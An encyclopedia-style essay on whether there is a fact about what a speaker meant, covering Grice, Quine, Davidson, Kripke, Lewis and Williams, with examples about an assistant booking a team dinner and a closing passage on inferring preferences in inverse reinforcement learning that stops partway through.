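# Is there a fact about what a speaker meant? Indeterminate intent and AI systems that follow it

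## What is a speaker's intent, and how can it fail to be settled?

A speaker's intent is what a person is trying to get across, or to get done, by saying something on a particular occasion. Philosophers have used the idea to explain how words come to have meaning. Psychologists and linguists study how listeners work out what a speaker has in mind, and engineers now build AI systems to carry out what their users intend. A speaker may not always have meant one definite thing, because people often speak before they have decided the details of what they want. Some philosophers, following W. V. O. Quine, go further and hold that no fact fixes what a person's words mean, however carefully that person has thought.

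Suppose a manager writes to her assistant, "Book somewhere nice for the team dinner on Friday, not too far." The assistant understands the message, but it doesn't specify a price, cuisine, time or maximum distance. The manager may have firm views on some of these and none on others. Anyone who acts on another's words, whether a colleague or a machine, has to fill such gaps, and how they should do so depends on whether the speaker already has an answer. A helper who wrongly assumes that the speaker has decided a detail may make the choice themselves while believing that they have worked out what the speaker wanted.

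### What words mean and what people mean by them

*Sentence meaning* is what words mean by the conventions of a language, whoever uses them. *Speaker meaning* is what a person means by an utterance on one occasion. The manager who wants "somewhere nice" booked means a restaurant, though the words could also describe a bowling alley. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" uses a question about ability to make a request. A person can also mean something without uttering a sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* retells a case from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson in which a woman, asked how she is feeling, pulls a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag.

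The classic analysis of speaker meaning comes from the Oxford philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) first set aside a different use of the word, as in "those spots mean measles", where adding "but he hasn't got measles" would be a contradiction. He wanted to explain the sense in which three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, which they can mean even if the conductor has made a mistake.

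Grice rejected the idea that an utterance means whatever it tends to make people believe. Many people who saw a man put on a tail coat would conclude that he was going to a dance, but the man has not told them so. A theory of general tendencies also explains only what a sign usually means, not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion. Grice treated the speaker's meaning on an occasion as basic and hoped to use it to explain what signs mean in general.

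### Grice's three intentions

He develops his analysis through counterexamples. One shows that meaning something takes more than acting with the intention of producing a belief in someone. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene, so that the detective will suspect its owner, has that intention. But he has not *meant* by the handkerchief that its owner did it, since the trick works only if the detective does not notice the intention behind it.

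So the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise what he intends, but this condition is still too weak. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he intends this. But the head would convince her whatever she thought about Herod's purposes, so he has openly let her know that John is dead without telling her.

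Grice identified the missing element by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X in a compromising situation with somebody else. Mr X would reach the same conclusion if he had found the photograph lying in his room. If the man draws the scene instead, the drawing will persuade Mr X only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. With the drawing, recognising the man's intention helps Mr X form the belief, so Grice was willing to say that the man meant something by it.

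Put together, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker produces it intending

1. that it bring about some response in an audience;
2. that the audience recognise intention 1;
3. that this recognition be part of the audience's reason for the response.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates all three conditions with a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention. The third condition requires this recognition to be a reason for the belief. Grice imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt was intended to make him blush. Grice thought the grunt means nothing, because the recognition causes the blush without giving the man a reason for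 it.

Philosophers have criticized these conditions as both too strict and too lax. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 does not intend to give the examiner a new belief. Grice later revised his account to say that the student intends the examiner to think that the student believes it. A station announcer who does not care whether passengers believe the departure times is harder to accommodate, because he seems to intend no effect on them.

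The philosopher Stephen Schiffer devised cases in which a speaker conceals part of what she intends. In one, Alice sings raucously to get Bob to leave the room. She wants him to leave partly because he recognizes that she wants him to, but she also wants him to think she is relying on the noise alone. She satisfies all three conditions, yet she has not told him to go. Schiffer showed how to build a further case of this kind against each added condition, and proposed that the relevant intentions must be common knowledge between speaker and hearer.

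On Grice's account, asking what someone meant is asking what effect they intended. If the speaker hasn't fully specified that effect even in her own mind, then what she meant is unsettled to the same extent.

Grice observed that listeners ordinarily assume a speaker intends what people normally convey by the words, and use the context to choose among readings. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes listeners ask the speaker afterwards. In a few very difficult cases, such as a philosopher explaining an unclear passage of his own, Grice thought the speaker's answer is "more like a decision" than a recollection. He considered such cases too special to matter much, but the dinner request suggests that they are common, because the manager may have no earlier intention to recall if someone asks her whether twenty-five minutes on a tram is too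 far.

### What a request is for

Requests need separate treatment because the person making one wants both to be understood and to get something done. Grice gives the example of a host who wants a greedy visitor to leave. If the host throws a pound note out of the window, he doesn't mean anything by it, because greed alone makes the visitor leave. If he points to the door instead, he is relying on the visitor to understand what he wants.

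In 1957 Grice took the intended effect of a request to be the act itself. By 1968, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he held instead that the speaker intends the hearer to *form the intention* to act, and has the act as a further aim. The change makes it easier to see where a request can succeed or fail. A *communicative intention*, the intention that a listener recognise what one is trying to get across, succeeds as soon as the listener recognises it. The assistant may understand the manager perfectly but be unable to book a table because every restaurant is full. Or he may misunderstand her, taking "nice" to mean "expensive", and by luck still book the very place she would have loved.

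A speaker's further purposes are not part of what she means. Grice held that only the primary intended effect counts towards what a speaker means, not the later effects she hopes will follow from it. If the manager hopes that the dinner will mend a quarrel in the team, that hope is not part of what she meant by the message, though it may be most of what she cares about. The same goes for a spending limit that she has firmly in mind but does not expect the assistant to gather from her words. So there can be a complete answer to what she meant but only a partial answer to what she wants done, and someone carrying out the request usually needs both.

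### Missing evidence and missing facts

A listener may be unable to say what a speaker intended for two different reasons. A. W. Moore states the difference precisely while discussing Quine in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. When two accounts contradict each other but all possible evidence is compatible with both, the choice between them is merely *underdetermined* if some fact makes one true and the other false, and *indeterminate* if there is no such fact.

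In daily life, a listener usually has only part of the evidence that could be gathered, so a matter can be underdetermined in a weaker sense even when one question would settle it. Suppose the manager writes on a Thursday evening with a date in mind, and the assistant cannot tell whether "Friday" means the next day or the Friday after. There would still be a right answer about which day she meant, even if she forgot it before anybody asked and no trace of it survived.

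She may have written "not too far" only to rule out the far side of the city, without thinking about anywhere nearer. It is then indeterminate whether a twenty-five-minute tram ride falls within her intent, and even a complete record of her thoughts as she wrote would not settle the question.

### Four kinds of open detail

The manager has what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls a partial plan, a commitment to an end with details left for later. Her silence on a detail can have several explanations. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap in what users ask of AI systems. We get four if we split the last kind by whether the user's eventual answer would be stable.

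An *unexpressed detail* is one the speaker has settled but not said, as when the manager has decided on a limit of forty pounds a head but forgotten to mention it. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that leaving such things out is normal even in a sincere and accurate request. In their example, Millie says that she wants to drink some milk but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she stays where she is. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. She is not, so her desire is narrower than the words she used.

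Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that Millie's report of what she wants is incomplete but not false. They compare her with two people who say that they live in Paris. One lives just outside the city limits and has to take the claim back when pressed. The other lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and has only left out a detail, as Millie has. Booth (2023), in *Underspecifying Desires*, likewise holds that "A wants p" can be true when p is necessary but not sufficient for satisfying the desire. By the same reasoning, the manager's intent can already be settled against a restaurant with a record of food poisoning, even if she has never considered the possibility, because she is disposed to refuse it.

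A detail is *indifferent* when the speaker does not care about it and any choice fulfils the intention. For example, two restaurants on the same street may suit the manager equally well. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when differences in preference determine what the person takes. Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that when reasons single out no option, the agent has to fall back on some process unrelated to reasons, and that under the right circumstances picking in this way is just as desirable as choosing. There is no fact about which of the two restaurants the manager intended, but this is not a problem, because the assistant can toss a coin.

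Other details would matter to the speaker, but she has not settled them. For example, the manager may never have considered whether the team should share dishes or order separately. If she would prefer sharing whenever and however the assistant raised it, this is an *unformed detail*, meaning that she has not decided yet but there is a dependable fact about what she would decide. Work on consumer choice allows for such cases. *Preference construction and preference stability* defends the view that people often construct their preferences when asked, and finds this view compatible with stable preferences.

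A *path-dependent detail* lacks even that dependable answer, because the speaker's reply would vary with how, or in what order, someone presents the options. The manager might call a place twenty-five minutes away too far if the assistant first showed her one ten minutes away, but close if it first showed her one fifty minutes away.

The best evidence that people have preferences like this comes from studies of gambling. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of this research, including a study that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose each bet about equally often. When later asked for the lowest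 price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

The method of asking seems to have decided which bet participants preferred. Economists who set out to discredit the finding reproduced it. Later experimenters did eliminate the preference reversals, but in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who ask a colleague to book a dinner have none of these to keep their answers consistent. However, the casino study varied the kind of question, not the order of the options, and how far its finding applies to everyday requests is an empirical question.

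All four kinds of detail look the same to someone reading the message, since it mentions none of them. Asking the manager does not always tell them apart, because "Somewhere Italian, please" sounds the same whether she is reporting a decision or making one on the spot. Rephrasing the question might expose a path-dependent answer, but the first question may already have given her a view she did not have.

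### Some details, or everything

In all of these cases, the speaker has settled some things and left others open. The manager wants a meal for her team, on a Friday, at a place she would count as nice. An *admissible interpretation* of her request is any reading that fits everything she has settled, and *local indeterminacy* means there is more than one such reading. Indeterminacy can be very widespread and still be local. *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning* (Schiffer 2017) describes a man in a park who tells a woman looking for her son, "A boy was here a little while ago". "Boy", "here" and "a little while ago" all have borderline cases, and Schiffer holds that virtually every utterance is vague in this way, which he considers fatal to Grice's programme. Yet the man has plainly told the woman something, and it is not that the park was empty all day.

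The broader, *global* claim associated with Quine is that no fact determines what a sentence means or what a term refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that this claim concerns what there is to know, not how well anyone can know it. It would apply to "dinner" and "team" as much as to "nice". It would also undermine the division into four kinds, because saying that a speaker has settled a detail presupposes that her thoughts have one correct description.

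Neither claim implies the other. A manager who had not yet thought about distance would leave the distance open even if Quine were wrong, and the vagueness of "not too far" is no evidence that "Friday" has no determinate meaning. Quine did not conclude that people cannot understand one another in practice, and an assistant who accepted his argument would still book a restaurant. Translators choose among the rival translations on pragmatic grounds, treating the speaker as a rational person who believes in much the same everyday objects as they do.

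## Can the evidence single out one interpretation of a speaker?

Quine built his case for rival translations by asking how much evidence a translator could ever have. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met. The language is unrelated to any she knows, and she can observe only how the speakers behave and what is happening around them. Quine called her task *radical translation*.

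Quine thought that sharing a speaker's language only makes interpretation more convenient. The assistant who reads his manager's message shares her language, but he still has nothing to go on except what people say and do in various circumstances. He takes it for granted that her words mean the same as his.

### Translating from scratch

A rabbit runs past and one of the speakers says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess, but the word might mean "animal" or "white". To test these possibilities, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker assents or dissents, because speakers do not usually volunteer everything they would agree to. She also has to work out how they express "yes" and "no", since gestures differ between peoples. Quine suggests that she repeat the speakers' own remarks back to them and guess that the word they regularly answer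 with means "yes".

She is gathering evidence of a sentence's *stimulus meaning* for a speaker at a given time. This consists of two classes of stimulations, those that would prompt him to assent to the sentence and those that would prompt him to dissent. Quine speaks of stimulations, such as patterns of light reaching the eye, rather than objects because a good enough fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one. Stimulus meaning also covers how the speaker would respond in situations that never arise, so Quine's argument allows for far more evidence than any linguist could collect.

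Stimulus meanings rarely match exactly. Suppose a certain fly lives near rabbits, and the speakers know this but the linguist does not. When they see the fly above moving grass, they will assent to "Gavagai?", but she will not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine saw no principled way to separate what the speakers know about the word from what they know about rabbits, so the linguist has to accept an approximate match. He still thought she could be right or wrong about that match.

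Most sentences are less closely tied to what is in view. To translate them, the linguist divides what she hears into words and pairs these with English words and constructions. These pairings, which Quine called *analytical hypotheses*, give her a translation for every sentence in the language, including those that no observation could test directly. Quine argued that another linguist could choose different pairings that fit the evidence equally well.

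### What "gavagai" refers to

Whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The sentence "Gavagai" therefore has the same stimulus meaning whether the word applies to rabbits, rabbit parts or rabbit stages. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage. Quine called this the *inscrutability of reference*.

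One objection to indeterminacy is that the linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would seem to rule out rabbit parts, but the native expression she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this objection, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a determined translator could always adjust the translation manual again.

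Quine also gave an example from a real language, Japanese, in which the phrase for "five oxen" consists of a numeral, a classifier used for animals, and a noun. A translator can attach the classifier to the numeral, as a special way of counting animals, and take the noun to mean "ox". Or she can take the noun to mean "cattle", a word for a kind of stuff, and read the whole phrase as "five head of cattle". Both translations describe the same animals. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his verdict that between the two accounts "there is no question of right and wrong".

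Systematically swapping what words refer to makes the general point without the example of rabbit parts. Suppose a language has two names, "Sol" and "Luna", and one predicate, "glows", and is used to talk about only the Sun and the Moon. On the ordinary interpretation, "glows" applies to whatever gives off its own light, which here is only the Sun. Now map each object to the other, and reinterpret every word by replacing each object with the one it maps to. Quine called a mapping used in this way a *proxy function*.

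| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Sol" | the Sun | the Moon |
| "Luna" | the Moon | the Sun |
| "glows" | applies only to the Sun | applies only to the Moon |
| "Sol glows" | true | true |
| "Luna glows" | false | false |

Longer sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" also keep their truth values, which depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Something glows" is true on both interpretations too, since "glows" applies to one object on each.

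In general, let *f* be a mapping that never sends two objects to the same one. If a name referred to *x*, let it now refer to *f*(*x*). If a predicate applied to the members of a set *P*, let it now apply to the members of *f*(*P*), the set of their partners. Then

*f*(*x*) is in *f*(*P*) if and only if *x* is in *P*,

so each simple sentence keeps its truth value. The mapping must keep objects apart. If it sent both the Sun and the Moon to the Sun, "Luna glows" would become true.

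An eclipse or a dying Sun would not expose the swap, because on the swapped interpretation "glows" means "is the partner of something that gives off its own light". If the Sun went out, "Sol glows" would become false on both interpretations at the same moment, so an interpreter cannot tell the two apart by watching when speakers assent. The interpreter must still use one interpretation throughout, because combining the ordinary "Sol" with the swapped "glows" makes "Sol glows" false.

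### Rival translations of whole sentences

These swaps change what words refer to without changing whether any sentence is true. Quine's stronger claim, the *indeterminacy of translation*, is that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still translate a whole sentence in ways that contradict each other.

Quine's argument about translation begins with science. An experiment tests many assumptions together, so a physicist who gets an unwelcome result can keep almost any one of them by changing others. Quine concluded that two theories, A and B, could make the same predictions about every possible observation but differ about things nobody can observe. Suppose two linguists who both accept A are translating a foreign physicist. They match his observation sentences to their own, but A and B imply the same observation sentences. One linguist can then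 attribute A to him and the other B, and nothing he is disposed to say will show that either is wrong.

Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is only the *underdetermination* that every science faces. The evidence about trees fits more than one theory, but nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed how translation differs. Even if linguists accept the same physical theory, and so agree on all the physical facts, including those about trees and electrons, they can still disagree about which theory the foreigner holds. Since Quine believed that the physical facts fix whatever other facts there are, he concluded that nothing makes one translation the right one.

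This reply depends on the assumption that stimulus meanings are the only physical facts that bear on translation. Robert Kirk argued that if Quine makes this assumption, indeterminacy follows at once and the comparison with physics adds nothing to the argument, but that the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Quine also did not produce two complete manuals that disagree in this way, and he acknowledged that doing so would mean translating an entire language a second time from scratch. The case for inscrutable reference is much stronger than the case for contradictory translations, because anyone can construct a proxy function in a few lines.

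The stronger claim also has consequences for belief. If one manual translates a sentence by a truth and another translates it by a falsehood, it is hard to say what a person who sincerely assents to it believes. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, finds such results awkward for our common-sense notions. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, built his own account around the link between belief and meaning.

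### Working out belief and meaning together

Davidson called his version of the task *radical interpretation*. His interpreter starts with evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. For instance, she might notice that a German speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. She can know that the speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means.

From this evidence she builds a theory of truth for the speaker's language, a limited number of rules for words that together yield a truth condition for every sentence. One rule might be that "der Schnee" refers to snow, and another that "ist weiss" applies to white things. Together they entail that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

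Davidson took this form of theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had assumed that the two sides of each such statement mean the same, but Davidson could not, because meaning was what he wanted to explain. Requiring only that the statements be true is too weak, because "Der Schnee ist weiss" is also true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green. The interpreter can reject that version by checking other sentences that contain the same words, because the speaker uses "Schnee" around snow and not around lawns.

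A harder problem is that people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, illustrates this with two kinds of sailing boat. A ketch and a yawl both have a small mast behind the main one, but on a yawl it stands further back. A ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged where the mast is. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

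The interpreter therefore has one piece of evidence and two unknowns, what the speaker believed and what he meant. If she knew one, she could infer the other, but at the start she knows neither. Without some further assumption, she could take "Es regnet" to mean that the weather is dry, provided she also supposed that the speaker always gets the weather wrong.

The *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should read a speaker as largely right and reasonable, excludes such readings. The interpreter first assigns each sentence a condition that she believes holds when the speaker accepts it. This provisionally fixes most of his beliefs and lets her work out the meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which is finding the speaker's thoughts reasonably consistent, and correspondence, which is taking him to respond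 to the same features of the world as the interpreter does.

Quine treated a similar rule as practical advice, because a translation full of silly remarks is probably a bad one. Davidson thought nobody could interpret without it. In his view, an interpreter cannot identify a speaker's mistakes until she has matched most of his sentences with her own, so she cannot begin by treating him as mostly mistaken. Davidson still allowed for errors that the interpreter can explain. If your friend had been looking into the sun, it would be charitable to say he misjudged the mast.

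Charity rules out many interpretations but leaves more than one. It cannot rule out the Sun and Moon swap, because the speaker is right about the same sentences under both interpretations. It also does not always settle whether a speaker has an odd belief or is using a word oddly. Davidson accepted that no general principle or evidence can force that choice.

### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson did not find this troubling. In *What is Present to the Mind?* (1989) and *Indeterminism and Antirealism* (1997), he compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but the two numbers don't conflict, and the room still has a real temperature. He likewise thought that a speaker's words could have several equally good interpretations, but unlike Quine, he didn't think this cast doubt on whether she meant something.

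The comparison with temperature scales suits the Sun and Moon swap well. A fixed rule converts one interpretation into the other, as a formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, and every sentence is true in the same circumstances under both. The swap also makes no difference to what a listener does. Asked to "point at Sol", a listener using the swapped interpretation would still point at the Sun, because "Sol" would refer to the Moon and "point at" would mean "point at the partner of".

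But Davidson extended the comparison to cases in which the truth of a sentence changes. Gross (2012) adapts one of Davidson's examples in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*. A speaker says that an object is green when her interpreter expected her to call it blue. The interpreter can take "green" in its usual sense and conclude that she has a false belief about the object. Or he can take her "green" to cover blueish shades as well, in which case what she said is true. Suppose nothing else in the evidence favours either reading.

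If the interpreter asks the speaker what she means, he has to interpret her answer too. She might reply, "By 'green' I mean green, not green or blueish," but if her "green" covers blueish shades, it covers them there as well. Davidson could therefore agree that she knows what she means and still deny that her answer decides between the readings. Other philosophers have looked for constraints besides charity that would decide between them, and Saul Kripke argued that even a complete record of her thoughts would not do so.

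Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig object that two such interpretations cannot both be correct. Suppose one theory makes "Alpha is a gavagai" true if and only if Alpha is a rabbit, and another makes it true if and only if Alpha is a squirrel. Together they imply that Alpha is a rabbit if and only if it is a squirrel, which is false if Alpha is a rabbit. Davidson answered that each theory describes a different language, and that we can assign the speaker's words to either language if we adjust the rest of our account of her. Lepore and Ludwig reply that her language would then be identical to two different languages. Gross thinks this misses Davidson's point that there may be no single language that is hers.

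They also question the comparison with measuring temperature. They argue that different scales can measure the same temperatures because numbers are richer, allowing distinctions that temperatures lack. But an interpreter, they say, may be using a language to describe that same language, which cannot be richer than itself. Gross answers that they have not shown why a measuring system must be richer than what it measures. For example, a straight line is no richer than itself, yet sliding it along its own length matches its points up differently while keeping every distance the same.

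This defends the logic of the comparison, but a listener also has to act. Suppose your friend later asks you to book a yawl for Saturday. You should book a ketch if he uses "yawl" for ketches, but a yawl if he merely misjudged the boat that went past. No conversion rule makes these the same booking. You could ask him to describe a yawl or show him some pictures, so the matter is probably only underdetermined by what you have heard so far.

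The case of "green" is different if no further evidence would help. Suppose the speaker asks a decorator to paint her door green, and his only paint is the blueish shade that she called green before. Whether he does what she asked by using it depends on whether her word covers that shade. She might call the finished door green in either case, and then both interpretations would predict her words equally well. But one would still imply that he had carried out her request and the other that he had not, whereas the two scales on a thermometer never imply different answers about whether a room is warm enough.

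## Could facts beyond behaviour rule out the rival interpretations?

The woman who wants her door painted green might object that she knows which shades she means, even if an interpreter can't tell from her behaviour. Quine and Davidson limited the evidence to behaviour and its circumstances. Other philosophers have looked for further facts that could decide between the interpretations, such as what a speaker knows about her own mind, the state of her brain, or what it would be reasonable for her to think.

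### Knowing what you mean

John Searle made the woman's objection in 1987, in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*. He agreed that if meaning is only a pattern of stimulation and response, nothing distinguishes meaning *rabbit* by "rabbit" from meaning *undetached rabbit part*. But he knew that he meant *rabbit*, and he understood the difference between the two. Searle concluded that Quine had unintentionally refuted behaviourism.

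A defender of Quine can reply that "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbit" is true on any interpretation that treats both uses of the word alike, just as "By 'green' I mean green" was. To answer this, Searle has to be aware of a difference between the two meanings before he puts it into words.

McGinn argues in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy* that the case for indeterminacy assumes the determinate meanings it seems to deny. We can ask whether "gavagai" means *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part* only if these are two distinct and definite meanings. So meanings must be determinate even if no fact settles which one a word expresses.

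McGinn's point limits what Quine can conclude, but it doesn't establish which meaning a speaker's words express. Similarly, two plots of land can have exact boundaries even if nothing settles which of them a badly drafted deed transfers. Someone who has to act on a speaker's words needs to know which meaning she expressed.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's challenge arises even if the speaker has all the self-knowledge that Searle could want. Kripke set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) as an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though he did not endorse it.

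Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should be 5, because until now you have used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. For example, 2 quus 2 is 4 and 55 quus 55 is 110. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion that you meant quus wild, but if it is false, some fact about you should make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants you a perfect memory and lets you cite anything in your mind or behaviour. If you still can't find a fact that shows you meant addition in the past, the same argument applies to what you mean now.

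The sceptic can also reinterpret any rule you say you learned for "plus". Suppose the rule was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. You have only ever counted heaps of a limited size, so perhaps "count" meant counting for small heaps and answering "5" for larger ones. If you explain "count" with another rule, she can reinterpret that too. A feeling or mental image that accompanies the word "plus" doesn't help either, because it doesn't determine what you should answer for 68 and 57. Searle would have the same problem if he said that meaning rabbit feels different from meaning rabbit part.

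### Would a complete brain scan help?

If your brain had a separate routine that produced "5" for large numbers, a complete scan would reveal it. If the scan showed only the usual procedure of adding digits and carrying, scientists could predict that you would answer 125. One might conclude that you meant addition because you were disposed to give the sum.

But some numbers are too long for you to take in during your lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that never arise. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without becoming a different kind of thing, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. You would also beat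 Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't mean you have the potential to become world champion.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions fixed what she meant, 28 would be the right answer to the question as she understood it. Jared Warren suggests counting only the answers people reliably give when clear-headed. But a clear-headed person who meant quus and consistently miscalculated might also answer 125.

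A scan could still settle many everyday questions about intent, such as whether the manager had decided on forty pounds a head before she wrote to her assistant. But scientists would need a rule for matching brain states to thoughts to interpret the scan, and the sceptic asks what makes one such rule correct.

Some philosophers answer that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact about a person that can't be explained in other terms. Kripke thought this desperate, because it leaves the fact mysterious. Boghossian replies that Kripke never showed such facts to be impossible, and John McDowell rejects the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can guide her. If they are right, Searle may simply know what he means. An interpreter would still have to find out, and their view doesn't provide a method for doing so.

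### White rabbits and rabbit ears

Gareth Evans looked for a constraint in the way words combine. In *Identity and Predication* (1975), he asked what "white" could apply to if "rabbit" applied to undetached rabbit parts. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out the difficulty using a brown rabbit with one white foot:

- If "white" applies to all white things, the foot is both white and a rabbit part, so "white rabbit" wrongly applies when only the brown rabbit is present.
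- If "white" applies only to parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" comes out right, but "white house" comes out wrong.
- If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, the foot's own parts qualify, and "white rabbit" is wrong again.

Jerry Fodor added a case in which a language has words for both rabbits and ears. A rabbit's ear is an undetached part of a rabbit, so if the word for rabbits is interpreted as "undetached rabbit part", the sentence "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true.

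Evans admitted that he had not shown that every such scheme must fail. Williams later worked out strange interpretations for a substantial fragment of English. On one of them, "rabbit" applies to momentary stages of rabbits, and "this rabbit was running" is true if an earlier stage, connected in the right way to the present one, was running. Proxy functions avoid Evans's problem because they reinterpret "white" along with "rabbit".

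Evans's examples therefore rule out careless rivals and make the remaining ones more complicated. He thought Quine had overlooked simplicity as a constraint on theories of meaning. But a theory isn't obviously true of the speaker just because it is simpler to state.

### Lewis on Karl and natural properties

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his past and what would cause him to act in different ways, and asked how we could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts this with Davidson's version of the problem, which allows only facts about behaviour.

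Lewis required that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of his actions and be roughly those we would have had in his place. This is a different kind of charity from reading Karl as mostly right, since someone given misleading evidence all his life may reasonably believe many falsehoods. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) wrote that he had posed the problem too individualistically, and that others of Karl's kind also matter. That may help with Smith. If the state that guides her arithmetic produces correct sums in most people, an interpreter has a reason to treat her failure to carry as a fault.

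In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis responded to the quus problem by arguing that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they capture real similarities between things. On his view, when two candidates fit a speaker's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the more natural one. "Plus" therefore means addition, because adding is doing the same thing however large the numbers get, while using quus requires a change at 57. In the same way, "green" means green and not *grue*, a property that something has if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards.

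Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness could apply both to physical properties and to mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without first working out which function is more natural. Naturalness also helps little in choosing between rival interpretations of ordinary requests. A sense of "green" that includes blueish shades seems about as natural as one that excludes them, and a limit of twenty minutes by tram is no less natural than one of twenty-five.

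### The most reasonable interpretation

In a 2015 interview on the nature of representation, Williams said that his first instinct when faced with "crazy interpretations" was to look for a missing constraint that would rule them out. The alternative is to accept that thoughts and words have less determinate content than we supposed.

Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) proposes such a constraint: the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most reasonable. Pautz (2021), in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, gives the exact condition. A person believes that *p* when she is in an inner state that plays the role of a belief and the most rationalising interpretation assigns *p* to that state. The interpretation has to fit what she perceives and what she is trying to do, and Williams explains the content of those perceptions and attempts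 separately.

Being reasonable in this sense takes more than consistency. Suppose someone has seen hundreds of green emeralds and expects tomorrow's emerald to be like them. If we interpret her thought as being about grue, with the change due at midnight, she expects tomorrow's emerald to be blue, though she has no evidence that anything will change. The ordinary interpretation makes her more reasonable. The view also gives us some reason to reject the Sun and Moon swap, on which someone who looks at the Sun forms a belief about the Moon.

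Williams's account requires facts about what is reasonable that don't depend on how we interpret people. Readers who doubt that such facts exist will doubt that they fix meaning. Even if they exist, they may not pick out a single interpretation. Calling the decorator's blueish paint green is as reasonable as refusing to, so the woman's door remains a hard case.

### Inferring goals from actions

AI researchers face a similar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring what a person wants from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show that behaviour alone is not enough to do this.

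They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* R scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts from it, just as Davidson's interpreter has to work out both belief and meaning from a speaker's behaviour.

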